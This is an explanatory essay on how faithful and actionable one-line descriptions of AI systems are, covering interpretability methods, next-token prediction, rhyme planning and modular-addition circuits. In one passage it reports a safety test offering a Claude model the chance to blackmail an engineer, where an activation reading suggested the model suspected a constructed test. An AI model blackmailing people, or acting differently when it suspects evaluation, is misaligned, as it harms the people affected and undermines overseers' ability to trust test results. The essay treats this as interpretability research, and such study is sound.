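# Faithfulness and Actionability of High-Level Descriptions of What AI Systems Do

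## What a one-line description of an AI system claims

A one-line description of an AI system is a sentence about what the system, one of its parts, or one of its internal states does or represents. "It predicts the next token" describes a whole language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. "This neuron detects years" describes one part of a model, and "here the model suspects a test" describes a model's state at one moment. Researchers and journalists write these descriptions, and language models now generate them in bulk.

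People need one-line descriptions because nobody wrote the procedures that a language model follows. Developers choose an architecture and a training objective, and training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and repeat every calculation exactly. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, this does not amount to understanding how the model does a task. A one-line description is meant to provide that understanding. Judging one means asking how it relates to the mechanism, which is the set of internal states and operations that produce a given behaviour.

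### From text to activations to the next token

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

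Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens: the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the text. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule as

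h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, MLP is the feed-forward block, and h′(ℓ) is the activation once attention has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Because the layers work by addition, researchers can ask how much any single part contributed to the result.

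A neuron is a single unit whose value is one number in an activation. According to Barez and colleagues, a neuron can be said to correspond to "blue" if its value is large whenever the current token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the value by hand pushes the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Few neurons fit this description. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. One popular hypothesis is that this happens because models store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap.

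For this reason much research has moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, and the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. To find such directions, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation h as a weighted sum:

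h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The d's are learned directions, usually several times as many as there are numbers in h, and training keeps almost all the weights z at zero for any one token. An SAE doesn't name its features, so somebody has to name them afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and their connections that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour. They test such claims with interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal state and observe what happens to the output. In the "blue" example, the change made by hand is an intervention, and it is stronger evidence than the rest, which is only correlation. Interventions still have limits. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model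 may also encode refusal in other places and forms. The steering result is therefore good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but not that it is how the model represents refusal.

### The system, a part, or a moment

Someone who says that a language model "predicts the next token" is describing the whole model on every input, and makes no claim about where in the model anything happens.

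A description of a component makes a claim about where in the model something happens. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods by which one language model writes labels for the neurons, features and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) of another. Typical labels for neurons are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s", and researchers have described some attention heads by the relation they carry out, such as the step from a country to its capital. These descriptions also generalise over inputs, but only about one part of the model. A model may handle dates well even if the neuron labelled "years" contributes nothing to that ability. Saying that the neuron "detects" years can mean that it is active when a year appears, or that the rest of the model relies on it to deal with years. Examining only texts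 on which the neuron was active provides evidence for the first, weaker claim.

Sentences about a model's momentary state have been produced in large numbers only more recently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text. In a safety test where a Claude model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the method produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as a sign of suspicion that the model had not put into words, but also warns that such sentences can be wrong. Even if this one is right, it describes a single activation, at one layer and one token of one prompt, so it doesn't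 show that the model "is suspicious" in general.

A one-line description can also confuse three things that Chalmers (2025) separates in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: the concepts active in a system, the propositions it represents, and its attitude to those propositions. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the system has been instructed to kill people or never to kill them. Even when a proposition has been identified, it might be a goal, a belief or a supposition made for the sake of argument. "Here the model suspects a test" attributes an attitude to the model. Finding that a feature for tests is active supports only a much weaker claim, because the same feature might be active when the user has asked about school exams.

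Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" is normally a claim about the weights, so one activation cannot show whether it is true.

### Marr's three levels

Two people can describe the same object differently without disagreeing if they describe it at different levels. The usual scheme of levels comes from the study of vision, and David Marr's *Vision* (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what problem the device solves and why. Shoppers expect that the order of the goods makes no difference to the bill, that buying nothing costs nothing, and that a refund cancels a purchase. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits these expectations. The next level is the procedure,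 including how the device represents its inputs. For example, it might use Arabic numerals and add from the rightmost digit, carrying as it goes. The bottom level is the wires and transistors that carry out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with quite different hardware.

Marr argued that the levels are only loosely connected. Many procedures can solve the same problem, and many devices can run the same procedure. Two programmers, for example, once used wooden construction toys to build a machine that plays tic-tac-toe. So a true description at one level doesn't determine the descriptions at the others. Checking a language model's sums won't show how it adds, just as
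checking the register's totals won't show whether it works in binary.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels to language models. It places the training objective, such as next-token prediction, at the level of the problem; representations and processes at the level of procedure; and artificial neurons and circuits at the level of physical realisation.

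| Sentence | Object | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "It predicts the next token." | whole system | problem |
| "It settles on the rhyme word before writing the line." | whole system | procedure |
| "This attention head maps a country to its capital." | component | physical parts, with a step of a procedure |
| "This neuron detects years." | component | physical parts, with a representation |
| "Here the model suspects a test." | momentary state | procedure (what the model represents) |

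The mixed entries are to be expected, since Ku and colleagues themselves remark that neural networks blur the line between procedure and realisation. Other researchers draw that line elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the bottom level for matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, about which, they say, people already know essentially everything. On their scheme, "this neuron detects years" belongs mostly to the procedure. The choice of level matters less than the fact that the sentence makes two claims, one about which part of the network is involved and one about what that part detects, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

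Philosophers of neuroscience dispute whether a description of function is just a description of a mechanism with some parts left out. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* argues that if people can define a task independently of any mechanism, then describing the function is a separate kind of explanation. Under either view, a one-line description of the problem an AI system solves can be true and contain no information about the mechanism, so it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the mechanism from it.

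### Accurate, faithful, plausible, actionable

A one-line description of an AI system may predict the system's outputs, describe its mechanism accurately, convince people, or help someone act. People often assume that a description that does one of these also does the others.

A description is behaviourally accurate if it predicts a system's outputs correctly, whatever happens inside the system. Two different descriptions can both fit many of the same outputs, as medical speech classifiers show. A program that sorts recordings of patients from recordings of healthy people might be described as "it detects the illness from speech". Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers on full recordings and, separately, on only the stretches in which nobody was speaking. On a collection of recordings of dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that affects speech, one set of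 acoustic measurements gave a score of 0.82 out of 1 for the full recordings and 0.90 for the silence. Background noise or microphone settings apparently differed between patients and controls. However, the dysarthria collection has only fifteen speakers, and on a Parkinson's collection the same measurements scored 0.74 with speech and 0.59 without. Success on silence also doesn't prove that the classifier trained on full recordings uses the same cue. But that cue was available, and "it detects the recording conditions" would fit many of the outputs as well as "it detects the illness from speech" does.

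A description is faithful if it is true of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. The standard source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who took both terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept confusing them. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the program never used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, since people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. This advice applies directly to machine-written descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf report that free-text explanations from language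 models are more plausible than other kinds but come with no guarantee of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Any short explanation loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it doesn't match what the model does. It is more useful to ask how faithful a description is for a particular model, task and region of inputs.

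The technical literature uses "faithful" in more than one sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an influential line of work on circuits calls an explanation faithful when it gives the same outputs as the model, which is behavioural accuracy. Their own stricter notion, explanatory faithfulness, concerns the steps in between. Suppose an explanation implies that the model should be in state sᵢ at layer i, and the model's actual activation there is xᵢ. The explanation is faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ and xᵢ match at each layer. Hardly any one-line description specifies a state for every layer, so a tester has to work out what the description implies about at least one internal state and check that.

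Finally, a description is actionable if it leads someone to a decision or repair they would not otherwise have made. This follows *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which calls interpretability work (research that tries to explain what goes on inside models) actionable "if it produces insights about an AI model" that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. The paper counts a decision as an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight.

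A description can be actionable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasons. Conversely, "Layers 7 and 9 interact together" may be faithful to the mechanism, but Orgad and colleagues cite it as the sort of finding that gives a developer too little information to track down a fault.

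### Questions to put to the sentence

Take "this neuron detects years" once more, and suppose that it arrives with no further explanation.

1. Which object is it about? The author may have studied a neuron, or a feature from an SAE, or may only have noticed that the model as a whole is good with dates.
2. At which level? "Years" may name what the neuron represents, or a step that the model carries out with its help.
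3. On which inputs does it hold? If the label rests on the twenty texts where the neuron was most active, nobody has yet looked at the thousands where it was weakly active, or at years written out in words.
4. Compared with which rival description? "It detects four-digit numbers" would fit most of the same texts. Prices and postcodes would tell the two apart.
5. For what decision? As a hint about where to look next, a rough label will do. An engineer who means to switch the neuron off in order to cure a model of wrong dates needs to know that the model uses it for dates, and what else it uses it for.

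## Judging a description of a whole system: "it predicts the next token"

"It predicts the next token" is probably the best-known one-line description of a language model. People use it to explain chatbots and, with "just" or "only" added, to dismiss them. The description can be a claim about how developers trained the model, the form of its output, or the procedure it follows internally. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and training after the next-token stage affects each claim differently.

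### Training, output and procedure

As a claim about training, "it predicts the next token" describes pretraining. Developers run the model on passages from a huge collection of text, and at each position the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that nothing in this objective favours text that is true, useful or inoffensive. Developers therefore train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to score responses as those people would, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Developers can also reward a model for solving problems correctly. Neither kind of reward depends on whether the response matches the next words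 of an existing document, so "trained to predict the next token" describes only part of such a model's training.

"It predicts the next token" is still true of a model's output after reinforcement learning, because the model still produces text one token at a time. But the word "predicts" fits less well. After pretraining, the model's probabilities estimate how a text like those in the training data would continue, while after reinforcement learning they reflect what earned reward. Even if we say the model now predicts text that human raters would approve of, there is no existing body of such text to check its predictions against.

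The sentence "it predicts the next token" contains very little information about a model's procedure, because training favours whatever internal steps lead to good predictions and doesn't specify them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with research at Anthropic on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so deciding where to put one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked out this procedure from the description alone, and reinforcement learning may change it again. The only way to find out how is to examine the trained model.

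### From "it only predicts tokens" to "it cannot plan"

People who use the label dismissively rely on an argument they seldom write out in full. They argue that a language model only predicts the next token, and that this only requires picking something likely to follow the text so far. Planning, however, means settling on something further ahead, and reasoning means working through intermediate steps. They conclude that a language model can't plan or reason.

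"It predicts the next token" is true of the model's output, but "it need only pick something likely" implies that the picking is easy. That is sometimes true, but after "23 × 17 =", a model that hasn't memorised the answer will predict better if it can multiply.

Critics sometimes describe a system's operations in unflattering, low-level terms, such as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions, and conclude that the system can't have some mental capacity. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing. The argument is valid only if the critic also gives evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently unable to have that capacity. Millière and Buckner add that researchers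 often can't settle this from a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data, so they have to study the behaviour and internals of trained models.

Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that language models can plan, because "it predicts the next token" could be true of a model whether or not it can plan. A typewriter is a collection of hammers, as a piano is, but it doesn't produce harmony.

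Some critics have tried to supply the missing evidence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates two things that are often confused: training a model to predict each next token of a correct text, and having a trained model generate text one token at a time. The usual complaint is about generation, where the model can't change a token it has already produced. The paper instead presents a failure that it attributes to next-token training itself, not to the Transformer, the layered architecture that language models use. It also points out that language models could still be poor planners even though they beat people at predicting the next token of web text. An argument like this could justify a conclusion about planning, because it identifies a way the objective might fail to teach a particular skill. But it supports a claim only about some tasks under one kind of training, which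 is much narrower than "it cannot plan".

An Astral Codex Ten essay argues against the inference by analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next token needn't contain anything that looks like guessing at tokens. The essay also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next, so people are "predictors" in much the same sense. The analogy to evolution is enough to defeat the inference without any theory of the brain, but like the piano, it shows only what is possible.

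### Shanahan's case for keeping the objective in view

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, does not hold the "just a next-token predictor" view, though often cited as its defender. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quotes Shanahan's statement that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and replies that this reduction underrates the models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan regrets the wording, says that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to", and denies intending any metaphysical claim by "just" or "really".

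Shanahan recommends keeping the training objective in mind when talking about chatbots, to avoid overestimating them. Chatbots write so much like people that users easily assume they have whatever else normally comes with such writing. Shanahan doesn't object to saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. In its original setting, though, the word "belief" applies to creatures that can check the world for themselves. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside and change their mind, which a simple chatbot can't do.

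This argument depends on whether "it" means the bare model or the product built around it. Shanahan writes that a large language model, in the strict sense, is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one, and that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. "It predicts the next token" is exactly right for that function. A chat application adds a loop that samples tokens and takes turns with the user. Other systems add images, web search, the ability to run programs, or a robot body. Shanahan thinks that with each addition, people need fewer caveats when they say the system believes something. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and revises the program has a way of checking its output that the bare model lacks.

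The recommendation is sound, but the same reminder can also make people underestimate a model. The best-known example involves a rhyming couplet.

### A rhyme word chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

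The model might produce such a line by improvising, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it might choose the rhyme word first and write towards it. The researchers expected it to improvise.

To see which it was, they built a replacement model, a more readable copy in which 30 million learned features replace the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on this one prompt. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

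The copy is imperfect, so the graph was only a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and with those features suppressed the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

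The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The new line doesn't rhyme, apparently because the injected feature overrode the rhyme, but it makes sense and leads up to "rabbit".

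The 70% figure measures how well an injected plan controls the line, not how often the model plans when left alone. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised in the other half or their replacement model lacked the relevant features. They also say that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. So the evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme word before writing the line, but not the broader claim that language models plan their sentences.

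Even the modest version shows that "it only predicts the next token" is not enough to establish what a model cannot do. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the couplet one token at a time, but it represented a rhyme before it reached the last word.

### Failures that the objective predicts

A label that hides the mechanism can still be useful if it leads to correct predictions about behaviour. The most thorough attempt to derive predictions from this label is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), whose title uses the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper asks what quirks a system would have if it were shaped by next-word prediction on Internet text and then used for something else. It compares such quirks to human back pain, which biologists have attributed partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

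Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so it shouldn't matter whether that solution is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. The researchers predicted that it would matter, and used Bayes' rule to explain why. Finding the most probable output for a given input means finding the output that maximises

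P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate solution fits the coded message. For a perfect decoder, this factor is zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second factor, how common the sentence is in general, makes no difference. A neural network's estimates are never perfect, so several candidates keep some probability and the more common sentence gains an advantage.

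GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made a mistake that shows the effect. The correct solution contained "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 the two words differ by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "chanted" 0.9 for fit and "changed" 0.1, but "changed" is twenty times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model picks the wrong word.

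McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because they had seen fewer examples. Probability of the input should matter too, but less. The expanded version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested five models on eleven tasks. The results for GPT-4 include these:

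| Task | Condition that should be easier | Condition that should be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | probable sentence: 51% | improbable word sequence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | probable result: 97% | improbable result: 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | probable result: 83% | improbable result: 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
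| Encode in rot-13 | probable input: 21% | improbable input: 11% |

A cipher that shifts letters by 12 is no harder to decode than one that shifts them by 13, but it is over a hundred times rarer in Internet text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but under 3% for every other shift. When it failed, it often produced a well-known saying. For example, it decoded a message about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be".

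McCoy and colleagues argue that some cases are harder for language models than others, and they explicitly do not claim that models can't do the harder ones. They also make no claim about the mechanism. They explain in a footnote that the model may never calculate the two factors in the formula, and that their analysis concerns only the problem the model has to solve, which is the top level in Marr's scheme. So the label passed a hard test of behavioural accuracy without describing the model's procedure.

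### Reasoning models and coding agents

Those results describe older models, from 2023 and early 2024. The first important change since then was the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to work through problems in a chain of thought, a long text written before the answer. If next-token training caused the earlier failures, this additional training might remove them.

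Optimizing a model for reasoning can remove some of the effects of training it to predict the next token. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. But the probability of the answer still mattered. On shift ciphers, o1 was right 47% of the time when the answer was least probable and 92% when it was most probable. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms and on the rarer cipher than on their common counterparts. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order, the common version, than at reverse alphabetical order. They conclude that anyone who infers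 a system's behaviour from its training has to consider every kind of training it received.

More recent evidence comes from unusual programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five esoteric languages, even with several attempts and error messages. People invented these languages mostly as jokes or puzzles, and one of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged Python and about 2,000 tagged Brainfuck.

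This looks like the predicted weakness on rare tasks, in models as recent as GPT-5.4. However, it is a weaker test of that prediction than the ciphers. A shift of 12 is exactly as complicated as a shift of 13, whereas the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the gap here could be due to rarity, difficulty, or both.

A follow-up shows that performance also depends heavily on the system around the model. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run programs without limit, and allowed three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 now solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The logs show that on Brainfuck, both models often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When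 the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64.

The results also suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, has about a sixteenth as many GitHub projects as Brainfuck. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace and only 15% in Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues suggest that Brainfuck is hard because the programmer must track a long series of memory positions that the code never names.

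"It predicts the next token" would therefore have been a poor guide for someone choosing a coding agent. It suggests weakness in rare programming languages, but the strongest agents got around that weakness by working in a common one. McCoy and colleagues anticipated this in 2024, writing that they expected a next-word predictor to do badly on their tasks and Python code to do well. Neither programming study varies the probability of the correct answer while keeping the task the same, so they don't show whether the models of 2026 still do better when the answer is an ordinary sentence.

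### Testing the label against a rival

The cipher results fit the label well, but a result favours one description over another only if the two lead to different predictions.

GPT-4's results rule out the rival description "GPT-4 has learned the rule for shift ciphers". Someone who knows the rule can apply it to any shift, so this description predicts similar accuracy at 12 and at 13. The results don't rule out another rival, "GPT-4 has learned statistical patterns from text", which predicts the same failures as the next-token label. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. People show some of these effects too, although the researchers suspect the effects are weaker in people and did not run the comparison.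 The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on text affected how GPT-4 behaves, but much weaker evidence that predicting one token at a time caused the failures.

The rhyming couplet experiment could test whether the model plans or improvises because the two descriptions imply different results. Changing the model's state at the line break should change the rhyme word if the model plans, but not if it improvises. "It predicts the next token" is compatible with both results, so the experiment couldn't have provided evidence for or against it.

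The same method works without access to a model's internals. Suppose a company wants to use a language model to copy names and amounts from typed invoices into a database, and a colleague objects that "it just predicts the next token". The objection implies that errors will cluster where the correct entry is improbable, such as a customer whose name really is spelled "Jonhson". The description "it copies what is on the page" implies no such pattern. The company can make up pairs of invoices with similar length and layout, one with ordinary entries and one with unusual ones, and compare the error rates. If the model makes more errors on the unusual entries, the staff know which ones to check by hand. If there is no difference over a few hundred pairs, the colleague's description may still be true, but it gives the company no reason to treat unusual entries differently.

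## Finding out how a function is carried out: the case of addition

"It adds two numbers" is a clear description of what a network does, and anyone can check it against the outputs. For a small network, the check can cover every possible input. But the description doesn't explain how the network adds. Researchers have examined the internals of several networks that add, and found procedures that differ from one another and from the method children learn at school.

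### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-understood cases are small networks trained only on addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. A clock face does this with p = 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59, so the inputs a and b each run from 0 to 58, giving 3,481 possible pairs. The network computes a score, or logit, for each of the 59 candidate answers c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

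The networks they analysed most closely had learned to place the 59 numbers on circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle ka, where k = 2πf/59 and f is a whole number called the frequency. If f is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. If f is 17, each number sits 17 places further round than the one before.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add with such a circle, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock:

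1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles ka and kb.
2. Add the two angles. This takes multiplication, because cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb), and the sine has a similar formula.
3. Compare the resulting point with the position of every candidate c.

The logits then follow the rule

logit(c) ∝ cos(k(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 59, so the network needs no separate step for taking the remainder.

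Multiplying two inputs is awkward for a feed-forward block, which in these networks takes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. Attention can do it, because it weights the information from one token by a number that it computes from others. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network in which they had fixed the attention, so that every token always received the same weight. This network learned to add perfectly too, and it also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a procedure that nobody had described before. They named it the pizza:

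1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the clock.
2. Take the average of the two points. This midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at the angle k(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a−b)/2)|.
3. Double the angle of this midpoint, from k(a+b)/2 to k(a+b).
4. Compare the result with the position of every candidate c.

The angle of that line depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on the same line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle needs no multiplication of inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a feed-forward block can easily compute absolute values. The logits follow almost the same rule as before:

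logit(c) ∝ |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint lies from the centre. When f = 1 (so k = 2π/59), the inputs in 5 + 4 differ by 1, so the two points are neighbours and the factor is about 0.999. The inputs in 33 + 4 differ by 29, so the points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, and the factor is about 0.027.

The factor is the same for every c, so it shrinks the highest-scoring candidate's lead without changing which candidate that is. With this one circle, the right answer to 5 + 4 beats its nearest rivals by about 0.0057, but the right answer to 33 + 4 beats them by only 0.00015. With a lead that small, a slight imprecision anywhere in the network could produce a wrong answer. A clock's lead is 0.0057 for every pair.

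Even 0.0057 is a small lead, so both kinds of network benefit from using several frequencies. On a circle with f = 17, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores −0.24 instead of 0.994. But an answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994 on that circle, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than twice 59. The network adds up the scores from several circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

A pizza network gains something else from extra circles, since a pair that sits almost opposite on one circle usually doesn't on another. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, for which the formula gives these factors:

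| Difference between a and b | f = 17 | f = 3 | f = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the network's representation of its inputs, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A clock network with three circles got every sum right, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b.

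### Telling the two procedures apart

The intact networks give the same answers, so telling their procedures apart requires more information, which the logits contain. For each of the pizza network's main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the logits respond to small changes in the representation of a or of b. A pizza network averages the two representations, so both changes should have the same effect, while in a clock network the effects should generally differ. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the pizza network scored 99% and the clock network 33%.

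To find out what determines which procedure a network uses, the researchers trained many networks with attention ranging from fully fixed to fully learned. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the clock, and those with wider layers tended to use the pizza, with a sharp transition between them. Some networks may combine the two, using a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. So someone who knows that a network adds perfectly, and roughly how it was built, still can't safely infer its procedure.

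The pizza account also doesn't explain how the feed-forward block doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that the block does something close to numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral whose exact value is ⅔cos(k(a+b−c)). The researchers confirmed this in 150 other networks.

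Yip and colleagues also looked into why the complete logits of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula. They attribute this to extra circles at twice each main frequency, which compensate for pairs that sit nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles but thought they contributed little to the final answer. The pizza procedure therefore seems to be an excellent description of each main circle on its own but a rougher description of the whole network.

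### Are they really different?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A problem modulo 91 can therefore be split into two easier ones, modulo 7 and modulo 13, which a network could solve in parallel.

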